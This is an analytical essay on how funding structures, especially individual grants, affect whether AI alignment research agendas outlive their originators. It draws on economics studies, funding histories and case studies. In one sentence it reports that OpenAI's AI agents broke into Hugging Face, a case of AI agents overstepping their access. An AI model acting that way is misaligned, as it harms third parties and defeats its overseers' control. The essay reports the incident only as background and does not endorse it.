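Russell and Dragan stayed at Berkeley for most of the first nine years of work on assistance games. Studying groups after professors like them leave could show how much a group depends on its leader. But professors sometimes leave because they have lost confidence in the research, in which case the agenda might have ended anyway. Economists have avoided this problem by studying scientists who died suddenly or whom a government expelled, since neither event was related to how well the research was going.

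### When a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. It identified 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author on a medical school faculty, then compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive. The two groups had published at similar rates until the deaths. Afterwards, the output of the stars' co-authors fell by 5 to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. Excluding papers written with the star made the fall smaller, but it was still clear.

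The co-authors' output never recovered, and the loss took three or four years to become statistically clear. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that co-authors could keep using the star's last ideas for a while, and that many felt the full effect only when they next applied for a grant. If alignment research is similar, an agenda might still look healthy a year after its originator left and then decline. The removal test, which is based on whether anyone is setting new problems after a year, could therefore be too generous.

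Output fell most among co-authors who worked on the same subjects as the star. It dropped by 12.2% for the quarter whose papers shared the most keywords with the star's. Working at the same institution made no clear difference, and neither did the star's connections to grant panels. The economists concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, but couldn't rule out other kinds of influence, such as a star's friendships with journal editors.

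These figures cover everything the co-authors published, so they can't show whether anyone continued the star's own research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) came closer in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They took 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 and identified the papers each had led in the last five years of life. An algorithm then collected other papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and they treated each collection as a small field. They excluded the star's own papers and compared these fields with similar ones whose stars had lived.

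After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so in a field that would otherwise have produced 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97, for a total of about 105. This small overall rise could be due to chance, but the change in who wrote the papers was clear and grew over time.

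Many of the new papers came from people who had worked in other fields, not from the star's old rivals. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders out. Outsiders seem instead to have been unwilling to challenge such a prominent figure. Fewer of them arrived where the star's collaborators formed a close group or could limit access to funding and publication.

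University research therefore depends on its leaders too, and the people who know the work best don't fully make up for losing one. But the loss isn't always bad for the subject, because a dominant researcher can discourage good work as well as inspire it. A funder who tries to preserve every agenda after its originator leaves might protect some that newcomers would have improved on or replaced.

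A field can outlive the agenda of the researcher who led it. The algorithm grouped papers by subject, and newcomers who start from different literature may study the star's subject for quite different reasons. If everyone studying natural abstractions in ten years were a neuroscientist who had never read Wentworth, the subject would be doing well, but it would be hard to say that his agenda had continued.

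Alignment research may also have too few outsiders for this kind of renewal. American medical schools and academic medical centres had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and the average star in the 2019 study had received $16.6 million in NIH grants. A newcomer could see that the subject mattered and that someone would fund it. There may be nobody waiting to enter a field like Kosoy's, which few people can explain. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to subjects with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small.

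Finally, a researcher who changes jobs, unlike one who dies, can still advise former collaborators. Naur thought such advice essential for passing on an understanding of a computer program. But when a researcher moves to another subject, potential successors may conclude that the old one wasn't worth their time, whereas a death gives them no reason to think less of the research.

### The professors whom the Nazis expelled

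The two studies of deaths provide little evidence about students, since Azoulay and colleagues mainly looked at established faculty. Germany in the 1930s provides better evidence. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and politically unwelcome people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians, or 18.3%. Those who left were younger and much more productive than the colleagues who stayed. They had produced almost half of the profession's output when papers are weighted by citations (Waldinger 2010, *Quality Matters*).

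Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin 5 of 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none. When the minister of education asked David Hilbert how mathematics was doing at Göttingen, he replied, "There is really none any more." Most of the posts stayed empty for years, and nearly all the expelled professors emigrated, so they couldn't go on supervising their students unofficially.

Waldinger used these differences to estimate how much a department's quality matters to its doctoral students. He followed all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938, some of whose careers lasted into the 1980s. He compared students from before and after 1933, both in departments that lost professors and in departments that didn't. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work.

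A fall of one standard deviation in quality, a large but not extreme change, made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish the thesis in a leading journal and 10 points less likely to ever become a full professor. These are big effects, because only 24% of all students published in a leading journal and 19% became full professors. Times Higher Education reported that students of highly cited professors suffered most.

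The professors who remained seem to have suffered much less. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no evidence that losing colleagues at their own university made them less productive, even when those colleagues had been outstanding. This fits the finding that sharing an institution with a star who died made no clear difference to co-authors.

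An established researcher may not need a department much. Someone like Byrnes, who had years of scientific training before he started on alignment, could lose little by working alone if he can still exchange ideas with people who study the same problems. Beginners, however, need a good supervisor close by for several years, so losing the leader does the most harm to the people who might have become successors.

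Waldinger measured the students' careers but not which problems they worked on, so we can't tell how many continued a professor's research after the expulsion. The expulsions probably did more damage than a single resignation at a modern university would, because they removed several professors at once from the worst-hit departments, and the government was also persecuting some of the students.

### Three alignment groups whose leaders moved

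There seems to be no similar study of alignment researchers, but the leaders of at least three university groups have moved elsewhere. David Krueger started his Cambridge group in 2021, the year of its LTFF grant, and left in 2024 for the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. His doctoral students at Cambridge were enrolled with the university, so his departure didn't by itself prevent them from finishing their degrees.

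Some of the group's best-known work was on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In 2022, Krueger's student Lauro Langosco led a paper about an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin. A team at DeepMind published research on the same problem that year, so the topic never depended on the Cambridge group. The group also had no single agenda for a student to inherit.

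Sam Bowman's group at New York University studied how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Bowman went to Anthropic for a sabbatical in 2022 and stayed, but the group continued for a while and he kept a role in it. In 2023, Julian Michael, a postdoc, led an experiment on debate, and Bowman co-authored the paper. Two experts argued for opposite answers to a question about a story, and a judge who hadn't read the story decided between them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from one expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

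Its members later dispersed. Michael went to the AI company Scale AI, and David Rein, who had led the group's work on a set of very difficult science questions, went to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The doctoral student Jacob Pfau joined the UK AI Security Institute and kept working on debate, which Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, had proposed with two colleagues in 2018. Pfau's move therefore brought him closer to the originator of an agenda that had begun outside New York University.

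Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI models, in 2024. There he continued one line of his research, using AI systems to describe the behaviour of other AI systems. Some of his best-known students had already left, including Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, and Collin Burns, who went to OpenAI. At Berkeley, Burns had led work on a method for detecting whether a model internally treats a statement as true, without using examples labelled true or false. Researchers elsewhere later tested and criticised this method, while Burns turned to the related question of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

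In all three cases, former members of the group stayed in the field. The group's main topics also continued, largely because people elsewhere were already working on them. An agenda like Kosoy's lacks that protection, and a university post wouldn't automatically provide it. The move also ended or reduced the group's yearly intake of new students, which is harder to replace.

This section includes these groups because their leaders moved, so they aren't evidence of how often professors leave. But they weaken the assumption that a secure job keeps a researcher in place. Bowman and Steinhardt both had university jobs of the kind independent researchers lack, and both found work they preferred elsewhere.

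### When a laboratory's money is late

Funding can also stop while the leader stays. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories that relied on the R01, the main NIH research grant. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the principal investigator can apply to renew it. Even when NIH approves the renewal, the new money sometimes arrives late, perhaps because Congress was slow to pass a budget or the investigator had to revise the application.

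Everyone in the study worked in a laboratory whose grant NIH eventually renewed. Some of these laboratories went more than 30 days without the grant before it was renewed, and the rest formed the comparison group. About a fifth of renewed grants had such a gap, and the median gap was 88 days. The two groups were similar in size, staff and funding. The laboratories with gaps had been publishing slightly more, so the gaps probably weren't a sign of poor research.

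Tham and colleagues used university payrolls to identify who worked in each laboratory, and tax records to follow them for five years after the grant expired. About 4,200 people worked in 600 laboratories with a single R01, and another 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories with more than one. The table shows how a gap in funding changed their prospects. The earnings figures cover only people with some US earnings every year.

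| Who | Change in the chance of having no US earnings | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, one R01 | +0.3 points (could be chance) | −5% (could be chance) |
| Doctoral students and postdocs, one R01 | +6.1 points | −20% |
| Other staff, one R01 | +2.6 points | −34% |
| Everyone, one R01 | +3.0 points | −20% |
| Everyone, several R01s | −0.9 points (could be chance) | Little change |

Even without a gap, the share with no US earnings rose from about 4% in the year before the grant expired to 12% five years afterwards. A gap added three percentage points, making the rise more than a third larger.

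About half of the additional people without US earnings, and about 70% of the students and postdocs among them, were missing from the 2020 census and had probably left the country. Publication records suggest that few continued their research abroad, since almost all of the increase among students and postdocs came from people who weren't publishing. The people who stayed in American universities were more likely to change jobs.

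A gap also made people leave sooner. They were immediately 5 percentage points less likely to be working at a US university, but this difference disappeared after two years as people from the other laboratories left too. The timing can matter a great deal for an agenda, because if a student leaves before teaching the next one, the group loses whatever nobody wrote down.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. The damage may begin before the money runs out, because nobody in the laboratory knows whether the grant will be renewed. One investigator said a technician had found another job by the time the grant arrived. Another had to warn staff six months in advance if their funding wasn't secure. Universities sometimes lent money to cover a gap, but the investigators said it was rarely enough to keep people.

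The study covers only laboratories that got their grants back. Losing a grant permanently is presumably worse than losing it temporarily, and only about a fifth of renewal applications succeed in a given year. So even in a well-funded science, a university group with one main grant can easily lose the people who might continue its work.

### The same gap for one person and for a group

When a university laboratory has a gap in funding, students and postdocs bear most of the harm. An independent researcher is responsible for the agenda, as a professor would be, but has job security closer to a postdoc's. A delay that would make a university group lose some of the people who might have continued its work can therefore make an independent agenda lose the person who started it.

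Short grants also bring more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that every renewal succeeds, but one in five arrives more than a month late, as with the R01. A laboratory with a five-year grant faces one renewal and a 20% chance of a gap. A researcher who lives on six-month stipends for five years needs nine renewals, and the chance of at least one gap is

1 − 0.8^9 = 0.87

The LTFF often answered much faster than NIH, so one in five may be too high for its grantees. But even if only one renewal in 20 were late, the researcher would have a 37% chance of a gap over the five years. These figures leave out the chance that the fund rejects a renewal.

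A funding gap is in some ways easier for a researcher working alone. A theorist has no staff to lose and no lab animals or rented laboratory to pay for, so one with savings can carry on for three months. Others can take a part-time job and return later without having lost their knowledge of the work. A laboratory that permanently loses a postdoc may take longer to recover. But a gap can end the research of someone without savings, and people new to the field probably have the least to fall back on.

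Having several grants seems to remove most of the danger. Tham and colleagues found no clear effect on employment in laboratories with more than one R01, and the investigators they interviewed said they could move salaries from one grant to another. An individual could also draw on several grants, as Kosoy did when the LTFF and MIRI shared the cost of her stipend. But most stipends are small enough for one funder to pay, and splitting one between two funders would mean twice as many applications for the same money.

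A second grant is much less useful if it fails at the same time as the first. When an NIH R01 grant arrives late, the laboratory's other grants are usually unaffected. In alignment research, many grants that seem separate have been funded by the same few wealthy donors.

### The shortages of 2022 and 2023

One of these fortunes disappeared quickly when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had begun making grants early that year, many of them for AI safety. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

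A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a forum post from July 2023, said that afterwards some people never received grants the fund had promised them, and some organisations were afraid to spend the money they had because the bankruptcy court might make them return it. Other funders covered part of the loss. This was much worse than a late NIH grant, because a laboratory still receives that money eventually and isn't asked to return what it spent on salaries the year before.

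The commenter thought FTX's generosity had also made the later shortage worse. FTX had a low bar for funding and spread its money widely, which encouraged people to start projects or move into the field. When it collapsed, there were more researchers than before and less money to pay them. Other funders then received far more applications in their next rounds than they could support.

The post's author, who was living on an LTFF grant, had heard much the same from grantmakers. For years they had complained of too few good people and projects, but within a month or two they were short of money instead. The author expected funders to become less interested in paying for training, junior researchers and recruitment. If they did, the lack of money will have cut off potential successors before established researchers, as late grants did in laboratories.

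Commenters disagreed about whether money was the problem. One had heard from staff at Open Philanthropy that they had too few people to assess grants. Another replied that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar after FTX failed, which is what a funder would do if it were short of money. Open Philanthropy could have been short of both staff and money, and either shortage would be bad for individuals, since a small grant can take about as much work to assess as a large one. A third commenter counted 135 AI safety grants from the LTFF in 2022 and 53 from Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy gave about 14 times as much money. This commenter thought a well-known organisation might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an unknown individual could get $10,000 from the LTFF.

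Someone else objected that the real divide was between people grantmakers knew and people they didn't. The histories of individual researchers fit this view better. Turner's team and Kosoy both received new LTFF grants within six months of FTX's collapse, whereas Möhn had failed to find support before FTX money was even available. A funding shortage probably harms an unknown person who wants to continue an agenda more than it harms the well-known person who started it.

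Organisations had some protection that individuals lacked. A commenter from FAR AI said that Open Philanthropy sometimes gave organisations an exit grant when it decided to stop supporting them, so that they had time to find other money. The same commenter thought Open Philanthropy handled its power well but called the field's dependence on it unhealthy. Commenters estimated that between about 40% and two-thirds of the LTFF's money also came from Open Philanthropy, so a researcher who applied to both was partly asking the same donors twice.

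### Funding that rises and falls with AI shares

There is far more money now, but it is at least as concentrated. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provided about 72% of the AI safety funding that Manifund could count for 2025. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving's staff expect to direct about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. They also advise dozens of other donors, some of whom have billions to give.

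Much of this wealth depends on technology companies, and a growing part of it on AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Neither man has published how much of his giving depends on those shares, so outsiders can't calculate how much safety funding would disappear if the shares lost their value.

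The exposure will probably increase. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5% of its own shares into a public benefit fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027, so charities will have to wait for much of this money and can't know what it will be worth.

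Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discussed a forecast of roughly $40 billion a year in new giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. The forecast assumes donors spend 10% of their assets a year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Only some of this money would go to AI safety, since many donors also care about poverty, health or animals.

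If Anthropic's founders gave away 10% of their pledge each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year from them, roughly what Coefficient expects from Good Ventures in 2026. If Anthropic's shares then halved in value, the field would lose about $560 million a year, more than Coefficient gave to AI safety in all of 2025. The one-tenth fraction is a guess, but even if it were much smaller, Anthropic's share price would still matter to many researchers.

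Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Her main example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

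The comparison with FTX has limits. Anthropic sells products that people use, and a fall in its share price wouldn't oblige anyone to return an old grant. Donors can also sell some shares and move the proceeds into safer investments. Some charities have already become more careful. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

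But diversifying is harder when the funders own similar assets. A group's grants from Good Ventures, Tallinn and an Anthropic employee might all shrink in the same month. Redwood could probably live on a large grant until asset prices recovered. Someone whose six-month stipend ended that month would have to apply for more funding at once, and might find that AI companies, the most obvious other employers, had stopped hiring for the same reason.

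## Whether the funding is the cause

A gap between stipends can stop an agenda that has only one researcher. If the five-premise argument is right, individual grants are also why there is only one. But the cause could instead be the kind of idea, the lack of anywhere else to pursue it, the researcher's temperament, or competition from AI companies.

### The kind of idea

Researchers in a mature science largely agree on what would count as an answer, so an outsider can often work out which problem comes next. Alignment theory lacks that agreement. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth argues that the field doesn't yet have the right way of thinking about its problems, and that finding one is a central part of the job. He compares the field to optics before Newton, as described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Writers at that time couldn't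 take any shared beliefs for granted, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and they often wrote as much in response to rival schools as about nature.

Wentworth thinks this makes alignment well suited to independent research, because somebody without an employer isn't committed to an existing agenda. He advises newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field don't have. His own ideas draw on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. This is good advice for finding a new approach, but it limits how many people could continue one. A successor might need most of the originator's background and the same sense of which problems matter.

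If this explanation is right, a professor with the same ideas would find it just as hard to produce a successor. Agendas would become less dependent on their originators once the field agreed on a framework, even if the grants stayed the same.

Wentworth's post also gives a reason to think that individual grants reduce dependence on one person. He says that few readers share a researcher's assumptions, so to get paid, the researcher has to write at length about why they chose their problems and tools and what results they expect. He summarizes Oliver Habryka's view as being that a successful applicant usually needs an application that shows real understanding, a reference from someone the managers trust, or convincing work online. Wentworth expects most newcomers to rely on their online work. They therefore have to publish much of the reasoning a successor would need, whereas a professor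 can explain it to students in a weekly meeting and never write it down.

### Nowhere else to go

Individual grants may also fund agendas that no department or company would host. In a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2019 grants, Habryka said that small projects were particularly short of money because larger funders concentrated on organisations. That round included Wentworth's first grant, $30,000 for a theory of abstraction. He had never been to graduate school, and few departments would have had an obvious place for him or the theory. If an agenda would not have existed without a grant, the grant is a poor explanation for its lack of students.

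This kind of selection would make any simple comparison with universities unfair. A professor has usually persuaded a hiring committee, a grant panel and several students that an agenda is worth pursuing before anyone asks whether it can outlast the professor. If a researcher couldn't persuade any of them, probably few others would take up the agenda, no matter who paid for it.

But some of these researchers may have chosen a stipend because it was the most attractive of several options. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before settling on alignment. He liked setting his own agenda and avoiding academic demands, and each grant application took him only about a day. Astera later hired Byrnes to continue the work he had been doing on a grant, so at least one employer was willing to support an unusual agenda.

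### People who like working alone

Wentworth wrote his post for people who would see having to set their own direction as a very big advantage. They may not want to manage staff or work on a colleague's problems, and a university salary wouldn't necessarily change that.

The originators' behaviour gives this explanation only limited support. Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner have all mentored newcomers at MATS. In *Alexander Turner*, a note on his $220,000 stipend, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund mentions that he had mentored several promising researchers. All three are willing to teach, though they may still dislike running a permanent group.

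Temperament could matter more among potential successors. Wentworth writes that the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers and organisations. Anyone who follows this advice will start an agenda instead of continuing one. A community that mostly attracts such people could have dozens of researchers starting agendas and hardly any continuing them, even if everyone who started one enjoyed teaching. If the stipends attract these people, the funding is still a cause of dependence, but not for the reasons in the five-premise argument.

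### Competition from AI companies

People who could continue a technical agenda can often earn much more at an AI company. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund acknowledges that Turner's stipend was high for the fund, but justifies it by pointing to what he could have earned in the private sector. A newcomer who wanted to develop his ideas would probably have received much less.

Salaried teams also lose people. Fortune (2024) names eight people who left OpenAI, including its co-founder John Schulman, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. The two had led the team trying to build an automated alignment researcher, and OpenAI disbanded that team after they left. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

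Agendas that require skills companies want, especially experimental work on language models, generally have the most researchers, even though competition ought to harm them most. This is partly because companies hire people to do the same research. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Arthur Conmy* describes a grant for Conmy to spend six months studying the inner workings of language models with the researcher Neel Nanda. Conmy later joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, so he left independent research but kept working on the same subject.

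Few companies want specialists in infra-Bayesianism, so they probably haven't hired away many of Kosoy's possible successors. They may have hired mathematicians who would otherwise have learned it, though nobody can count them. The low pay and short contracts of grant-funded work also make it easier for companies to recruit researchers. Competition from companies could therefore be one way individual grants make an agenda depend on its originator, rather than a complete alternative to the funding explanation.

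### Comparing funding and dependence

An agenda funded by individual grants can spread to other researchers, and an agenda can depend on one person even within a salaried team. The table gives one example of each combination of funding and outcome.

| Main source of money | Depended on one or two people | Continued without the originator |
|---|---|---|
| Individual grants or mentor programmes | Shard theory, which faded after Turner turned to other work | Activation steering, which many groups now develop |
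| Salaries from an organisation | Agent foundations at MIRI, where the team ended after two leaders lost confidence in it | Debate, which began at OpenAI and continued elsewhere |

Turner hasn't completely abandoned shard theory. The MATS page for his mentoring stream, *Team Shard*, lists him as an independent researcher and invites fellows to make the theory more mathematically rigorous. If Turner revives the theory by returning to it, that would be further evidence that it depends on him.

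A salaried team can start an agenda that other people continue. Debate, for example, began at a large company, and the New York University group continued it. Individual grants also helped it spread. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Joe Collman, a newcomer, $10,000 to study debate under David Krueger's guidance.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, supported agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, and then turned to policy and public communication. One staff member disagreed with the last change, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should keep drawing on its experience in agent foundations.

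MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but had become increasingly pessimistic about whether its work would yield significant results in time, according to that month's newsletter (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own money, but decided to part ways. The researchers had salaries and colleagues, but their jobs still depended on two people's confidence in the work.

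Abram Demski, a member of the team, described the consequences in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had been out of work for a little over a month and had no new funding. He had also spent much of that year's research time on discussions about the team's future, and later on grant applications and job hunting. He still planned to continue his main research programme, which is about when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is difficult because the system has to trust a successor that may be more intelligent than it is, so it can't predict in detail what the successor will do.

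Yudkowsky set out this problem with Marcello Herreshoff in 2013, and Demski continued the agenda after Yudkowsky had moved on to other priorities. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski reports that grants and donations covered his work for 2025 and 2026. He mentored four newcomers through AI Safety Camp, and two of them became co-authors of a paper he had already drafted. At least this part of agent foundations passes the removal test. MIRI is therefore only a partial example of dependence, because one of its research problems could survive without the team's two sponsors even though the team itself couldn't.

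The rest of the team seems to have gone separate ways. A commenter on the June newsletter, who was helping the researchers find somewhere new to work, said they hadn't agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. The commenter expected an umbrella organisation to host them as individuals in the short term. They had worked for the same employer for years without developing a single agenda that any of them could lead, as one would expect if the subject itself causes each researcher to develop their own approach.

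Working for an institute may even have made Demski's research harder for others to continue. MIRI had kept some of its work secret, so outsiders couldn't build on it. Demski thought the secrecy had also slowed the work by cutting off feedback. After he left and lost his salary, he planned to publish more and let other people join his research calls, which may have made it easier for someone else to take over his research.

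### Activation steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a particularly simple method. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then added the difference to the activations for a new prompt:

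new activations = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

Here *h* stands for the activations for the new prompt, *h₊* and *h₋* for those from the contrasting pair, and *c* for the strength of the change. The method requires no further training of the model. With the love and hate pair, a model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. When Turner and colleagues applied a pair about weddings at the best layer, the share of outputs that mentioned weddings rose from about 2% to more than 90%. On another model, the method reduced a standard measure of toxic language from 0.134 to 0.112, with some loss of fluency.

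The paper lists Turner and David Udell as independent researchers. Their co-authors included people at MIRI, MATS, the University of Bristol and Anthropic, so individual grants weren't the only source of support. Turner wrote much of the original forum post, and Gavin Leech of Bristol later wrote the main text of the paper from it. In this case, an academic still helped turn work first published on a forum into something other academics could cite.

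Other researchers soon worked on steering without Turner's direction. Four months later, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) proposed a different way to choose the change, which is to average the activations for a set of texts with the desired property and subtract the average for a sample of ordinary training data. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites work on steering many behaviours at once, choosing which layers to change, and making models follow instructions better. It also cites a paper on avoiding side effects, written by a team that included Jacob Pfau and Sam Bowman of the New York University group. These researchers posed new problems about the method as well as using it, so steering passes the removal test. Turner's broader aim of understanding a network's motivations may not have spread as far.

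Steering may have spread while shard theory faded because steering was easier to test. Anyone who could run a small, openly available model could try steering it, and Turner and colleagues found most of their example prompt pairs in minutes, while shard theory had no equally quick test. The researchers' temperament and the type of grant can't easily explain the difference, since Turner and Udell worked on both ideas and the LTFF supported both in the same period.

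But other researchers were also developing activation steering. Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, using a slower method that searched for each vector separately. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a method similar to Turner's in 2023. Steering would probably have become popular without the grants to Turner, though perhaps later or in a different form.

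Agent foundations allows the opposite comparison, because some researchers in the area were paid salaries and others received individual grants. In the round that included Wentworth's first grant, the LTFF gave Daniel Demski $30,000 for independent research on agent foundations. Demski and Wentworth had both attended MIRI's summer programme, where researchers liked their ideas. MIRI's employees later seem to have each had their own approach, much as grant recipients did. The two comparisons suggest that whether an agenda depends on one person has more to do with the kind of idea than with who pays for the work.

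### Why four examples can't settle it

The table shows that individual grants are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agenda to depend on one person. It doesn't show how much the grants change the odds, because anyone looking for an example of each combination can probably find one, whatever the true pattern. The grants might double the risk or have no effect.

Even a much larger table could mislead. Suppose that 70% of theoretical agendas and 10% of experimental ones depend on one person, no matter who pays. Suppose also that 80% of the agendas on individual grants are theoretical, compared with 20% of those in organisations. The share that depends on one person would then be

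individual grants: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

organisations: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

Agendas on individual grants would appear to be more than twice as likely to depend on one person, even though the funding made no difference. Comparing theoretical agendas only with each other would remove this error, but similar errors could remain if the researchers differed in temperament or ability.

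### A study of narrow decisions

A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won an individual grant with those who narrowly missed one. The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) scoring system makes this possible in principle. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023. An applicant averaging 3.0 was probably much like one averaging 2.8, except that only the first received money. The managers also scored applications most carefully near the threshold, where this study would need accurate scores.

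The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. An application that scored 2.3 would therefore have succeeded in early 2022 but failed a year later. Comparing such applications from the two periods would provide a second test, although FTX's collapse also made it harder for applicants to find money elsewhere during that time.

The researchers running the study should choose the outcome measure before they look at the results. They could ask whether the agenda had a continuer three years after the application. The people judging this shouldn't know who received a grant. An agenda that had ended should be counted as having no continuer, not left out, because the grant itself might affect which agendas survive long enough to attract anyone.

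A study comparing funded and unfunded applicants would also need to record what happened to the unfunded ones. EA Funds expects that some people who can't get funding in time will start a doctorate or take a safer job. Others might find another funder or give up. The study would therefore measure the effect of a grant compared with a mixture of alternatives. Only a comparison with applicants who went on to work on the same agenda at a university or organisation would reveal much about the difference between individual and organisational funding, and those applicants wouldn't be a random group.

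Another danger is that managers who liked an applicant might have nudged a score over the threshold. An unusual number of scores just above it would be a warning sign of this. More seriously, a study of narrow decisions could miss the people whose agendas matter most here, because few originators may have scored near the threshold. The fund describes typical applicants near its threshold as students or recent graduates with some promise but nothing exceptional. Wentworth's 2021 application was not near the threshold, and most of the managers gave it the top score.

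Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding threshold would also require a lot of applicants. If 20% of the agendas in one group and 50% in the other were continued by someone else, a simple comparison would need about 36 agendas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the figures were 10% and 20%, it would need about 200 in each group. A threshold comparison would need more, because it also has to allow for differences in applicants' scores. The fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023. If a tenth of them fell near the threshold, that would be about 88, and many of those wouldn't have involved an alignment agenda.

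### Following originators into salaried jobs

Following agendas before and after the originator gets a salaried post may be more practical. The idea stays the same, and the originator's temperament probably changes little. Researchers could count the new problems that other people posed and pursued in the three years before the move and the three years after. Because the whole field has been growing, they would compare the change with the change in agendas whose originators stayed on individual grants.

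Suppose the average number of new problems a year rises from one to three among originators who get jobs, and from one to two among those who don't. The estimated effect of a job is then one additional problem a year. This estimate would be misleading if employers hired people whose agendas were already becoming popular, so the two groups should also have followed similar trends beforehand. It would be useful to include people whose jobs ended. For example, MIRI ended an entire team at once, so the timing is less likely to reflect any one member's recent success.

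A study could compare how many people worked on an originator's agenda before and after the originator got a job. If more people joined soon after the job began, funding would look important. If nothing changed, the kind of idea or the originator's temperament would look like a more likely cause. But a job might bring students, job security and academic status together, and the comparison wouldn't show which had helped. Byrnes's move to Astera gave him a salary but not a university's supply of doctoral students, so grouping his case with a professor's could hide the separate effects of salary and students.

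### What the grant data leave out

The LTFF's public database gives names, amounts, dates and short descriptions for many of its grants. Combined with CVs and publication records, the database might be enough for a small study of originators who later got jobs. The study would miss some people because the fund stopped requiring every grantee to appear in public reports, as *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* explains. EA Funds plans to keep publishing a database for its new fund, with private grants included only in overall totals.

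Outsiders can't use these records to study narrow decisions, because the records leave out unsuccessful applicants and everyone's scores. The Long-Term Future Fund did publish examples of grants that it narrowly accepted or rejected in 2024, but fictionalised them to protect the applicants. The real records presumably still exist. Some applicants agreed to let Lightcone Commons see theirs, according to *Closing the LTFF*, but that isn't necessarily permission to use them in a study.

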